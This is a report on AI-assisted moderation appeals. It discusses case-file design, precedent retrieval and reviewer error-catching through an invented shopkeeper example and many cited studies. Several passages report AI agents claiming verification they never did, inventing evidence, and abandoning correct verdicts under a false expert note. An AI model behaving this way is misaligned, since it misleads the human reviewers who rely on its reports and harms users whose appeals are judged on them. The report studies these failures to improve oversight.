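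In the full system, three copies of the model GPT-4o read the notes and vote, and three non-native moderators decide only when the copies disagree. The system judged 171 comments with 78% accuracy, against 71% for GPT-4o alone. But the moderators saw only 28 of those comments, and the copies agreed on the other 143 and were wrong about 31 of them. For appeals, the note-writing stage is the useful part, because under the stricter reading of EU law a person would have to see all 171. The notes also did not make up for gaps in factual knowledge. On comments that mainly required cultural knowledge, the system scored 75%, slightly below GPT-4o alone at 78%.

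Transcripts also lose the speaker's tone. Kath and colleagues cite a system for classifying short spoken conversations that reached 92% accuracy using both tone and words, compared with 86% and 88% for models that had only the text. They also cite research in which language models cleaned up toxic language when explaining it and so removed the words that mattered. An agent that does this might describe a vicious message as "hostile remarks about a neighbour", which would unfairly help the person who wrote it. The reviewer therefore needs the original words, the translation and a link to the recording.

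### Separating facts from inferences

"A woman holds up a printed page and reads from it" describes the shopkeeper's video, while "a woman threatens a competitor" is a wrong inference from it. *Transparent and Controllable Recommendation Filtering via Multimodal Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) presents a system for filtering people's feeds that assigns description and inference to different models. The first may only "see and describe" an image. The second applies the rules and must base any match on explicit facts in the text or image. The system is designed this way because models often make associations that go beyond the evidence and make poor use of what the picture shows. Both failures could occur in the shopkeeper's case if one model read the transcript and went straight to a conclusion.

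Agents can also report checks they never made. In the seller appeals that Du and colleagues studied, a second reviewer re-examined cases that first-tier staff had rejected, often by consulting a supplier database or checking an invoice. Language models given only the first reviewer's material tended to produce claims they could not verify, such as "the supplier documentation appears authentic." Such a claim is worse than a gap in the case file because it implies to the reviewer that somebody has already checked.

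Their remedy was to make the system record four things for each case: the evidence, the action that checked it, what the result implied, and the decision. If no evidence supports an essential check, the system marks the check as missing and asks for more information. This requirement raised agreement with the human experts from 70.8% to 87.5% in an offline test, and adding structured records of past cases raised it to 95.8%. The study used about 260 cases, 136 of them in live operation, and reserved a fifth of the rest for testing, so the offline percentages seem to be based on only about 25 cases. The scoring also counted a request for more information as correct when the human had needed tools the system lacked, so part of the gain comes from cases the system declined to decide.

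The system went live in January 2026, and its proposal matched the human decision in 132 of the first 136 cases, or 97.1%, although the paper elsewhere gives 96.3%. It never proposed reinstating a seller whom the human reviewer kept blocked. Du and colleagues attribute the mismatches to checks that staff made with internal tools the system could not access. A content appeals agent could have the same problem if, for example, it cannot open a deleted thread that a human investigator can.

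### Writing the summary

Summarising removes qualifications as well as detail. Xie, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), using evidence from 120 UK parliamentary inquiries. In each inquiry, they rewrote one claim from each of two witnesses to include two limitations, such as a small sample or a short time window. Eight language models then each wrote a committee report. When the reports cited one of these claims, they dropped both limitations 47% of the time. The rate ranged from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 65% for GLM-5.3-Flash, and a prompt that spelled out the committee chair's duties lowered the average to 33%. Human annotators disagreed widely about what counted as a lost limitation, so the comparison between models is more reliable than the rates.

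In an appeal, a commenter's "I think it's the same man who wrote to my brother" could easily become "a commenter identified the author". The reports also left out more than half of the witnesses' claims. That may be reasonable in a short report, but it would be serious if a case file left out the only neighbour who confirmed the letters.

The same models rarely repeated a false statement that they could check. Xie and colleagues put a wrong procedural fact into one lawyer's arguments in US Supreme Court cases but left the official record correct. Only 2.9% of the models' rulings adopted the error. The models may have remembered some of the cases, so the result does not prove that they consulted the record. Still, an agent is probably better at rejecting a false date in a user's appeal, when the platform's log contradicts it, than at preserving a witness's doubt. Similarly, in one review of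 147 AI-written medical chart summaries, clinicians found 46 omissions and only 5 invented statements.

The order of a summary also matters. *MoMoE* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for Reddit that gives moderators the verdict first. It combines the votes of small language models, each trained on one community or one type of violation, and GPT-4o turns those votes into an explanation with three layers. The top line gives "Remove", "Keep" or "Review", a reason, and whether the models agreed. The second layer gives the most influential model and the vote, and the third gives the full record, with a confidence score and some suspect phrases from the comment.

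On 30 communities absent from the system's training data, the best versions had F1 scores of 0.72 with the community models and 0.67 with the violation models. F1 balances missed violations against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Goyal and colleagues checked 120 explanations, and all matched the system's record of its own decision. That shows the explanations were faithful, but a faithful explanation can still support a wrong vote. GPT-4o chose the suspect phrases after the vote, so those phrases may not be what influenced the models, and it looked only for signs of a violation. Goyal and colleagues did not test the explanations with working moderators.

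For an appeal, the notes from LLM-C3MOD are the better example to follow. Seeing "Remove" at the top may help a moderator with a long queue of new comments, but an appeal exists because somebody disputes the decision to remove.

### How the removal label steers the agent

The agent learns early that the platform removed the video as a threat, and this can affect how it treats everything else. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) studied a close parallel. It used language models to judge whether other AI agents had completed tasks such as moving records into a new database. The judges could use tools to open the database and count the rows.

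Each judge first assessed a task three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The judge then assessed the task three more times with an added note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently found that it failed, or succeeded, whichever contradicted the judge's verdict. The notes led judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts, and had some effect on all four judges in all five sets of tasks. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work led them to reverse about 10%.

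In 75% of the harmful reversals by Claude Opus 4.7 and 67% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge investigated, reached the correct conclusion, and then gave the note's verdict instead. These two models also reversed themselves more often in runs where they investigated more, although harder tasks might explain both the extra investigation and the reversals. The two smaller models more often stopped early or made up evidence. So an agent could find the letter, describe it correctly, and still write a summary that supports the removal.

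A typical removal label, such as "Violation: credible threat, confidence 0.97", has most of the features that made the notes influential. It is a conclusion presented as fact, with high confidence, from an official source. Brown and colleagues found that notes phrased as conclusions swayed the judge far more than notes phrased as requests to check. Attributing a note to an expert had the largest effect, and attributing it to an earlier AI judge had the smallest, though still a substantial one. On four of the five sets of tasks, false notes of failure did more damage than false notes of success. If that carries over to moderation, a mistaken removal label would mislead an agent more than a mistaken "no violation" label.

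These findings suggest that the agent could begin with the instruction "compare this video with the rule on threats" and write its description before it opens the enforcement record. It would still see the label later, but a note partway through the work had only about half the effect of one in the opening instructions or at the end. Nobody seems to have tested this order on appeals.

Warnings help but have a drawback. Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and also counted how often the note corrected a wrong verdict.

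| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews | 5% | 12% |
| Guidance drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Required evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Second model checks verdicts of failure | 16% | 29% |

Making the judge cite evidence barely reduced the harm. Source links in a case file therefore do little to keep the agent impartial, though they help the reviewer check its work. The warning line was much more effective, but the researchers wrote it knowing what kind of note the judge would receive.

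The parallel with appeals is imperfect because removal labels are informative. Facebook's restoration rate of about 16% for violence and incitement suggests that the label was usually right by the platform's own standards, so an agent with no other information should believe it. But the label is the decision under appeal. If the agent counts it as evidence that the decision was correct, the reviewer receives the same opinion twice and may mistake the file for independent confirmation.

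User reports could have a similar effect. In another of Xie and colleagues' tests, models chairing a scientific review were given three vague reviews and one detailed review that disagreed with them. The models sided with the vague majority in 48% of decisions, but reached the same verdict in 31% when given the paper alone. In a smaller test, the rate of siding with the majority rose from 28% with two vague reviews to 62% with four. By analogy, forty reports that say only "this is a threat" might outweigh one careful explanation from the shopkeeper, especially if the file gives the number of reports without their contents.

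### Whether a second model can find what is missing

A platform might have another model check the file before a person reads it. The best recent evidence on whether this works comes from medicine, where AI systems draft consultation notes and summaries of hospital stays. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single error. Some notes lacked a fact from the consultation, and others had one added or altered. Eight versions of an AI judge read the transcript and scored the notes.

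When the error was an addition or alteration, the judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. For omissions the figure was 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance. When notes were judged one at a time, as they would be in a real check, none of the eight designs could usefully tell incomplete notes from complete ones. Better wording, repeated votes and automatic prompt optimisation did not solve the problem. Fox and colleagues' explanation is that a judge can compare an invented sentence with the transcript, but an omission leaves nothing in the note to compare.

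One method splits the open question of what a note omits into many small ones. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and a model then checks whether the note contains each one. This found 24.6% of the omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. A single prompt that followed the same procedure found 36.9% of the omissions, but still missed nearly two thirds and raised false alarms on 6.2% of complete notes. Both methods failed when the note still stated the removed fact in full elsewhere.

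In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) addressed a related difficulty: a long record contains hundreds of facts that nobody needs. They trained a small model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences doctors would put in a summary. A language model then checks whether the 100 most important sentences are in the AI's draft. For each of 25 admissions, two clinicians reviewed the top ten suggested omissions from this system and from one that used a language model throughout, without knowing which system had made them. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of the first system's 250 suggestions as meaningful omissions, compared with 83 of the second's 250. Both clinicians confirmed 71 of the first system's suggestions and 17 of the second's. The check took less than 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents per summary. The study did not measure how many omissions the system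 missed.

An appeals platform could use both ideas. One model could list the facts in the shopkeeper's video before it receives the case file. If it processed the picture as well as the sound, the list should include the letter. Another model could learn from past appeals which passages reviewers cited when they reversed a decision, though it would also learn to ignore whatever those reviewers tended to overlook.

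In these medical studies, the checker had the full transcript or hospital notes, so it had access to everything the summary left out. An appeals agent, however, may never have retrieved yesterday's photograph of the letter. A second model working from the same material can notice that the summary omits the letter in the video, but it can't list a photograph that neither model has opened. Only a new search or a question to the user could uncover that photograph.

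### A poor and a good case file

An agent could send the reviewer this about the shopkeeper's video, in a continuation of the invented case:

> The user posted a video saying that a shop will burn on Friday and asked followers to share it. The video was removed as a credible threat, with a confidence of 0.97. The user claims it was a warning. The user has one earlier violation. The suggested outcome is to confirm the removal.

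Nothing in the file is made up. The video includes those words, the caption asks people to share it, and the account has an earlier violation. But the file leaves out the letter and the police, the word "claims" casts doubt on the user, and the earlier violation was a copyright complaint about background music. A reviewer would have to open the video to discover any of this, and nothing in the file suggests a need to.

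A good case file keeps the user's words intact and connects each claim to its source. Software can do part of the checking. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) describes an audit of insurers' web pages in which code first discards or downgrades findings that lack enough evidence. A person then checks the quotation, its context, the legal or medical source and the counterargument. Code can easily confirm that a quoted sentence occurs in a transcript, but a person has to recognize that the sentence comes from a letter.

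The file should also contain evidence for both outcomes. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) offers a template for using AI to help report illegal content under the Digital Services Act. The template requires each agent to give at least one argument for reporting and one against, with the relevant rules. An agent that must always argue both sides may invent a weak argument, so it should be free to write "none found".

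A better file for the shopkeeper might look like this. The entries are invented, and each would link to a document or a point in the video.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Software removed the video on 3 March under the rule on threats. No person reviewed it. |
| User's own words | "Ich habe nur den Brief vorgelesen. Ich wollte die anderen warnen." (Translation: "I only read out the letter. I wanted to warn the others.") |
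| Content | 0:02: a woman holds a printed letter up to the camera. 0:07: she reads "Am Freitag brennt dein Laden". 0:14: she says three shops received the letter. 0:27: she asks recipients to go to the police. |
| Rule | The version of 3 March prohibits threats of violence but allows people to quote them in order to report or condemn them. It has not changed since. |
| Evidence for confirming | The words name a target and a day. The caption, "Bitte teilen", does not explain that they are a quotation. |
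| Evidence for restoring | The letter is visible and contains the same words. She tells people to contact the police. Two commenters write that they received the letter too. |
| Inferences | She is probably quoting somebody else's threat. The agent cannot establish who wrote the letter. |
| Searches that found nothing | Local news and police notices from 1 to 4 March contain no report of the letters. The search covered public web pages only. |
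| Open questions | Is the letter genuine? Does the video show a private address that the platform should ask her to blur? |
| Account history | One earlier removal, for copyright in background music. No earlier removals for threats. |

The empty search is little help in deciding whether the letter is genuine, because local newspapers may not have heard about a letter that arrived the day before. Recording where and when the agent looked lets the reviewer judge how much the result matters, or search again somewhere else. If the agent left the search out, the reviewer wouldn't know that it had found nothing. If it wrote "no evidence that the letters exist", it would be suggesting without good reason that they were made up.

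This file doesn't suggest an outcome, but it still leans towards restoring the video. That is acceptable because the evidence supports restoring it, and the reviewer can check that evidence in 40 seconds. Adding precedents would introduce another source of slant, because the agent would have to choose which of the platform's past decisions about quoted threats to include.

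## How precedents are found and used

A large platform probably has enough past decisions on quoted threats to support either outcome for the shopkeeper's video. The agent can show the reviewer only a few of them, so the reviewer's idea of how the platform treats such posts depends on how the agent finds and picks them.

### Finding similar cases

The platform first runs every past decision through an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The platform stores each list with the post, the outcome and the rule applied. When the shopkeeper appeals, the same model converts her case into a list, and software compares it with the stored ones. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which for two lists *a* and *b* is

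$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products. The bottom corrects for the overall size of the numbers. A result of 1 means the two lists have the same proportions, and a result near 0 means the texts have little to do with each other.

The software takes perhaps the fifty highest-scoring cases and discards those from an older version of the rule, or from a language or region where the words mean something different. The agent puts a few of the remaining cases in the case file. Strict filters can discard useful precedents. For example, German decisions on quoted threats may be rare, and the filter could remove an Austrian or French case with exactly the right facts.

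Moderation systems already use this kind of search for first decisions. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version from Meta that finds the two nearest safe and two nearest unsafe examples and passes them to a language model, which decides. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CaseLaw, a successor from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, in which the sixteen nearest of 40,000 past cases vote on the new post. Each past case has its own minimum similarity and votes only if the new post reaches it. If no case qualifies, the post goes to a person. An appeals agent could use the same minimums without the vote, and write "no close precedent" when no case qualifies instead of listing poor matches.

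### Why the nearest wording can be the wrong precedent

Suppose the library holds two earlier decisions. In one, a man wrote "Am Freitag brennt dein Laden" under a rival shop's advertisement, and the platform removed the comment as a threat. In the other, a teacher read out a threatening note sent to her school and asked parents to contact the police, and the platform restored her video on appeal. The teacher's case is the better precedent because she, like the shopkeeper, was reporting somebody else's threat, even though the man's comment contains the same threatening sentence as the shopkeeper's video.

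A toy version with three numbers per case shows the effect. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and few of them have such a clear meaning.

| Case | Threatening language | Shops and fire | Reporting a threat | Similarity to the video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper's video | 3 | 3 | 1 | |
| Man's comment, removed | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Teacher's video, restored | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.65 |

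The man's comment scores much higher because the shopkeeper's request to go to the police has little weight compared with the rest. If the platform multiplied the "reporting" number by four in every case, the scores would become 0.73 and 0.79, and the teacher's video would rank first.

A platform can get a similar result by searching on a structured description of each post instead of its raw text. Lu and colleagues trained a model to extract a post's topic, main claim and type of expression, along with the original passages most likely to matter. In a test on 2,000 posts from a dataset about hostility between men and women, searching on the original text found 65% of the violating posts, compared with 73% for a summary and 85% for the structured description. The share of harmless posts correctly cleared also rose, from 69% to 88%. For threats, the type of expression is probably the most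 useful field, since it could record that the speaker is quoting.

The description also has to be the same each time. When Lu and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol describe the same posts five times, the five nearest precedents changed for 11.6% of the harmless posts, so two shopkeepers with identical videos could receive different precedents. The five precedents never changed with the purpose-built model.

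### How past mistakes return as precedents

A decision that was correct when it was made may be wrong under the current rule. Lu and colleagues tested a rule change that altered the correct label for 10,000 of 50,000 posts. One language model kept receiving examples with the old labels, and its average precision, the share of its labels that were correct, fell from about 65% to 54%. CaseLaw, whose library was updated, fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%. Differences in the systems' design may explain part of this gap, because Lu and colleagues' version of Class-RAG lost more than 13 points even though its library could be edited.

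Some decisions were wrong from the start. *The Gray Area* (2026) reports that 13.54% of about 4.3 million moderation actions on Reddit belonged to disputed cases, and that experienced moderators often corrected less experienced ones. If a precedent library keeps the first action in such a case instead of the correction, it preserves the less experienced moderator's mistake. Meta had a similar dispute in 2023, when a news outlet posted a video of a Pakistani politician's speech calling for the hanging of public officials. Two reviewers reached opposite conclusions before specialists decided that the video could stay. The case could later serve as a precedent for removing quoted threats or for keeping them, depending on which decision the library holds.

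Removals that nobody appealed are harder to classify as right or wrong. Suppose a platform removed 1,000 posts that quoted threats, and 300 of the removals were wrong. If 60 of those 300 users appealed and 50 won, the library would show 950 removals and 50 restorations. More than a quarter of the 950 would be mistakes, but the record would not distinguish them from the correct removals.

A search by similarity alone would also return mostly removals, because the library holds nineteen times as many. Lu and colleagues recommend keeping the labels balanced for this reason. An agent that has already seen the removal label may skew the results further toward removals if it searches for "credible threat against a shop" but not for "warning about a threatening letter".

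The agent's own errors can also become precedents. If a slanted case file leads a reviewer to confirm a wrong removal, and the platform records the result as a human decision, the next agent can cite it and another reviewer can follow it. After a few rounds, a case file could cite five human decisions that all stem from one misread transcript. Nobody seems to have measured this effect in appeals, but Lu and colleagues warn that near-identical cases can multiply a labelling error in much the same way.

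Chen and colleagues tested how a model responds to a corrupted library by swapping every label in Class-RAG's library and removing the explanations. The system then called 99.49% of harmless texts unsafe, including nearly all those it had classified correctly before, but called only 12.29% of unsafe texts safe. The researchers attribute the difference to the underlying model's safety training. The texts were prompts for AI image generators, and no real library would have every label wrong. Still, if appeals agents have the same asymmetry, wrongful removals in a library will do more damage than wrongful restorations.

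### Experiments on precedent

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) provides the main evidence that precedents help people. Its 95 participants came from three Reddit communities and two groups of crowd workers. The Reddit users decided whether comments should stay up, and the crowd workers rated how toxic posts were. With one method, participants worked from written guidelines. With the other, they saw 15 similar past cases and marked the ones that applied, and the marked cases then determined the answer. In four of the five groups, using past cases matched the group's recorded judgements more often than using guidelines, by 16 to 23 percentage points. Language models gained 21 to 33 points in the same four groups.

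Participants who saw the past cases also gave a free answer, which they could base on the cases or not. In those four groups, free answers were not significantly better than answers from guidelines alone. The fifth group, a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, showed the opposite pattern. Free answers improved by 20 points there, while binding answers did not improve significantly.

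Precedents produced no clear gain in four groups where people could decide freely, so adding them to the case file may do little for consistency unless the appeals reviewer must also say which ones apply and explain any departure from them. Making precedents fully binding would leave the reviewer with no decision to make. It would also repeat past errors, because Chen and Zhang measured accuracy against what each group had already decided. In their simulations, results became unreliable when only one or three cases were retrieved, so an agent should examine more precedents than it shows the reviewer.

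Precedents also affect the agent that writes the file. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 65 borderline requests for refunds, warranty repairs and similar claims, each with three near-identical past cases. Changing only the recorded outcomes from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 39 percentage points. A warning that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect to 22 points. Three of the six Claude and GPT models also followed the recorded outcomes, but the largest model in each family did not.

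The facts of the past cases influenced all seven models, unexpectedly making them more likely to approve a request when it appeared beside weak complaints than beside strong ones. In one case, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek approved the request in all six runs when the past cases were weak complaints, such as a shower head that sprayed slightly sideways, but in none of six when they were strong ones, such as a flat with no running water. Neither set of past cases included outcomes. A shopkeeper's hurried video might similarly look more suspicious beside a carefully worded police warning.

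Correct precedents can also do harm. When Yao and colleagues gave two models retrieved cases with the right outcomes, the models agreed with a human panel less often than with no precedents, by 20 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 15 points for GPT-6.1 Sol. The comparison covered only 39 requests, and the written policy did not clearly settle most of them. Still, the result is a good reason for the agent to describe the facts of an appeal before it searches for precedents.

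Even a perfect search for precedents would leave disagreement about borderline posts. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), people compared conflicting decisions by two models on posts from the social network Bluesky and chose the better one. Their agreement was 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the models disagreed, they tended to cite different parts of the policy. A case file should therefore give the rule behind each precedent, since two removals that look alike may have been made under different rules.

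### Choosing and labelling precedents

The best protection against repeating past errors is to give more weight to decisions that a second person confirmed without seeing the agent's file or the first outcome, since neither could have influenced that person. An automated removal that nobody appealed should count for very little, however closely it matches the current case.

The agent can also show the closest case on each side, as Class-RAG does with its safe and unsafe examples. This prevents a common outcome from crowding out a rare one, but it can make an easy appeal look balanced. The file should therefore say if one side has only a distant match. And because the facts of a precedent can distort a comparison even without an outcome attached, the reviewer needs to know what separates each one from the present case. For the shopkeeper, the entries could look like this:

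| Precedent | Outcome | How it was decided | Difference from the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man writes the same sentence under a rival's advertisement | Removed | By software, never appealed | He made the threat himself |
| Teacher reads out a note sent to her school | Restored | On appeal, confirmed by a second reviewer who had not seen the first outcome | The note named no day |

The removal of the man's comment was probably correct, despite its weak history. The last column shows why the removal doesn't help decide the shopkeeper's appeal.

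A model could also state what a set of precedents has in common. *CHAIRO* (2026) trains a model to produce similar examples, derive a rule from them and decide. In an appeal, such a rule might help the reviewer see a pattern, but because the model would have written it, the reviewer would have to check it against the platform's policy.

### Whether precedent suits moderation

In Verfassungsblog, Griffin and Stallman doubt that a consistent body of reasoned appeal decisions is realistic or even desirable, and they quote the view that court-style precedent is "doomed to fail" on large platforms. Platforms keep revising their rules to cover situations nobody anticipated, so even an independent body that tried to follow its own decisions would often have to depart from them. Reviewers can also word their reasons narrowly to limit a decision's effect on later cases.

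An agent could avoid many of these problems by retrieving only the current rule. Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025), in *Classification is a RAG problem*, built a hate speech system that looks up passages of written policy. When they added three groups to the list of protected groups, the system enforced the change without retraining, with an F1 score of 0.972. Edits sometimes had side effects, though. Removing homeless people from the list lowered detection of attacks on Trump voters, who were still protected, from 94% to 85%.

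The written rule in the shopkeeper's case allows people to quote threats in order to report them, but it leaves open how obvious the quotation must be. The platform answered that question when it restored the teacher's video. If it now keeps the shopkeeper's video down and can't name a relevant difference, she has good grounds to call the decision arbitrary, and the Digital Services Act forbids arbitrary handling of appeals. Treating like cases alike is part of fairness even where rules change often. The platform needs a reason to decide like cases differently, even if precedent isn't binding, and a new rule can be that reason. If the earlier decision was wrong, the platform should correct it and decide the new appeal properly rather than repeat the mistake.

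In its charter, the Oversight Board (2023) calls its past decisions "highly persuasive" where the facts, policies or other factors are substantially similar. This is less rigid than strict precedent and closer to the practice of the European Court of Human Rights, which normally follows its earlier judgments but is not formally bound by them. *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future* similarly argues that the Board resembles a human rights tribunal more than a domestic court.

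The weight of a Board decision also depends on how the Board reached it. The Oversight Board's bylaws (2025) allow all members to review a panel's draft of a standard decision before it becomes final. A panel alone votes on summary decisions, which cover cases where Meta has already reversed itself. Summary decisions have no precedential value, according to a decision about a derogatory image of Kamala Harris and Tim Walz (Oversight Board, 2024).

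This distinction would matter to an agent working on the shopkeeper's appeal. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists a 2026 summary decision on four removed posts that showed graphic content to raise awareness. The posts had a similar purpose to hers, so a search could well rank the decision highly, but a file that presented it as a precedent would be wrong, because the Board does not treat it as one. A platform that handles thousands of appeals a day can't write full reasons for each one, but it can record who decided each appeal and how.

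Meta also considers context when it applies the Board's rulings to other posts. According to Meta's *Oversight Board cases*, the company extends a decision to "identical content with parallel context" where technically and operationally possible. By that test, a ruling on the man's comment would not extend to the shopkeeper's video, even though both contain the same threat.

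## Which errors the reviewer can and cannot catch

If the agent offers the man's comment as the closest precedent for the shopkeeper's video, a reviewer who reads both can see that he was making a threat and she was reporting one. If the agent never finds the teacher's video, the file is also misleading, but the reviewer can't discover the omission by reading it carefully.

### Six kinds of error

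The table sorts errors by what it takes to catch them. The examples extend the invented shopkeeper case.

| Error | Example | What catching it takes | Can a reviewer with one case detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction inside the file | The summary mentions an earlier removal for threats, but the account history lists only a copyright removal | Reading the whole file | Yes |
| Claim that a linked source refutes | The summary describes a threat to a competitor, but in the recording she tells people to go to the police | Opening the link | Yes |
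| Missing evidence | The agent never found the photograph of the letter that she posted the day before | A new search or a question to the user | Only if something prompts a search |
| Wrong framing | The file asks whether the sentence is threatening, when the dispute is about whose threat it is | Starting again from the video and the appeal | Sometimes |
| Wrong or outdated rule | The file quotes a version without the exception for reporting threats | Knowing or checking the current policy | Sometimes |
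| Pattern across many cases | The agent's transcripts never include text that people hold up to the camera | Comparing many files | No |

A reviewer can check a case file thoroughly and still miss that its framing is wrong. Almost every sentence in the poor case file for the shopkeeper was true, so a reviewer who compared each one with the video would find little to correct. To catch the error, the reviewer has to ask what the file should have been about, and answer without help from the file.

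An outdated rule can also mislead reviewers, because the quotation is accurate and the link works. Experienced reviewers will notice if an important exception is missing, but they are less likely to notice a change from last week, which they may not have heard about yet.

Even a reviewer who decides every case correctly cannot detect patterns across cases. Reviewers restored the Colombian cartoon in almost every appeal, but the faulty entry in Meta's matching bank kept causing new removals. A reviewer who saw one of those appeals had no reason to suspect that there were others.

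### Why missing evidence is different

Lawyers who use AI to draft court filings face the same problem. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a lawyer can catch an invented citation by checking a legal database, but nothing in the draft shows that the software missed a controlling precedent. The lawyer would have to redo the research to find it, so reviewing the draft cannot be enough "even in principle".

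In appeals, a reviewer can sometimes notice that the agent has left something out of the file. A reviewer who knows football may wonder why the file includes no information about a match for a comment about "Saturday", and a user may mention the missing item in the appeal. But the reviewer needs a clue like these, and a well-written file may not contain one.

Like the AI judges of clinical notes, other AI reviewers miss omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed answer keys that had either two wrong entries added or two correct ones removed. Two smaller models caught 71% and 86% of the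 wrong entries but only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. A larger model found 37.5% of the missing entries, but it also proposed more than five unsupported additions for each key that had no errors.

People may be less lopsided. Fox and colleagues collected published figures on human reviewers of medical documents. In one study, clinicians who had the source document found 50.4% of omissions, which Fox and colleagues regard as an optimistic upper bound. In another, twelve radiologists found 62% of missing words on average, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. These readers could either check the source or notice the gap from the wording of the text. An appeals reviewer can do neither if the agent never retrieved the photograph.

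### The chain from error to correction

A reviewer corrects an error only if four things happen in order. The evidence against it must be within reach, and the reviewer must look at it, recognise what it means, and act on it. Each step depends on the ones before it, so the conditional probabilities multiply:

$$P(\text{caught})=P(\text{reachable})\times P(\text{looks}\mid\text{reachable})\times P(\text{recognises}\mid\text{looks})\times P(\text{acts}\mid\text{recognises})$$

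If each of the four steps succeeds 80% of the time, the reviewer catches only about 41% of errors (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

A reviewer may notice an error and still not correct it. For example, they may see that the shopkeeper is reading from a letter but confirm the removal anyway, perhaps because the queue is long and an override requires a written explanation, or because the recommendation in the file is to confirm.

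Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 files and 100 of them are misleading. In 60 of these, a linked source contradicts the misleading claim. The other 40 lack evidence that the agent never found. Suppose also that reviewers open the linked source half the time and, when they do, recognise the error 80% of the time. They discover the missing evidence in 10% of the files that lack it. For simplicity, assume they always act on what they recognise.

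| What reviewers do | Caught: refuted by source | Caught: missing evidence | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the source half the time | 60 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 24 | 40 × 0.1 = 4 | 72 |
| Open every source | 60 × 0.8 = 48 | 4 | 48 |
| Open every source and recognise every refuted claim | 60 | 4 | 36 |

A reviewer who opens every source catches twice as many errors among the 60 files, but 48 errors still pass. If the reviewer also read every source perfectly, 36 would still pass, all in files with missing evidence. Catching those would require a better search by the agent or the reviewer.

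Because reviewers don't know in advance which files are misleading, the extra checking means opening sources in 500 more files to catch 24 more errors, or about 21 files per error. At an assumed two minutes per file, each additional catch takes about 42 minutes. That seems reasonable for a closed account but excessive for a deleted comment that nobody will read again.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured how many more defects a reviewer catches as it checks more, using an AI reviewer instead of a person. The reviewer checked drafts against company financial statements, looking up one line at a time. It caught none of the planted defects with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The first lookup helped most because the reviewer chose the defective line about twice as often as a random choice would have. A moderator with time for only one link could benefit similarly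 by checking the claim that matters most. But the reviewer reached 100% because a lookup could expose every defect, and lookups can't expose every defect in the 40 files that lack evidence.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of error checks in the US food assistance programme SNAP, also separates flagging errors from correcting them. In its standard setting, AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and human reviewers correct 80% of those, so 64% of detectable errors are corrected. With perfect flagging, that figure would rise to 80%, but the types of error that AI cannot detect would remain.

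Once a case is flagged in this simulation, it receives no ordinary review, so an unsuccessful correction is final, whereas a reviewer may still find an error in an unflagged case. A case file's list of open questions could have a similar but smaller effect if reviewers answer only the listed questions.

### What physicians missed in AI-drafted messages

For the catch rates of actual people, the closest evidence is a study that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. It concerns replies to patients, which physicians increasingly edit from AI drafts instead of writing themselves. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, the researchers asked 20 practising primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area to review 18 drafts in a simulation. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it. Fourteen drafts were sound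 and four contained a serious error:

- a typing error in the name of a medicine
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

These errors correspond fairly well to the kinds found in an appeals file. The vaccination advice matches an outdated rule. The reply about the child matches wrong framing, since advice about stomach viruses can be accurate and still be wrong for that child. A physician had enough information to catch this error because the child showed textbook signs of the condition.

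PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed, on average, two thirds of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error. Only one corrected all four drafts, and only five dealt with the child's ketoacidosis. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, at roughly a quarter to a third of each. With one or two examples of each type and 20 participants, the study could not have detected a modest difference between the two types.

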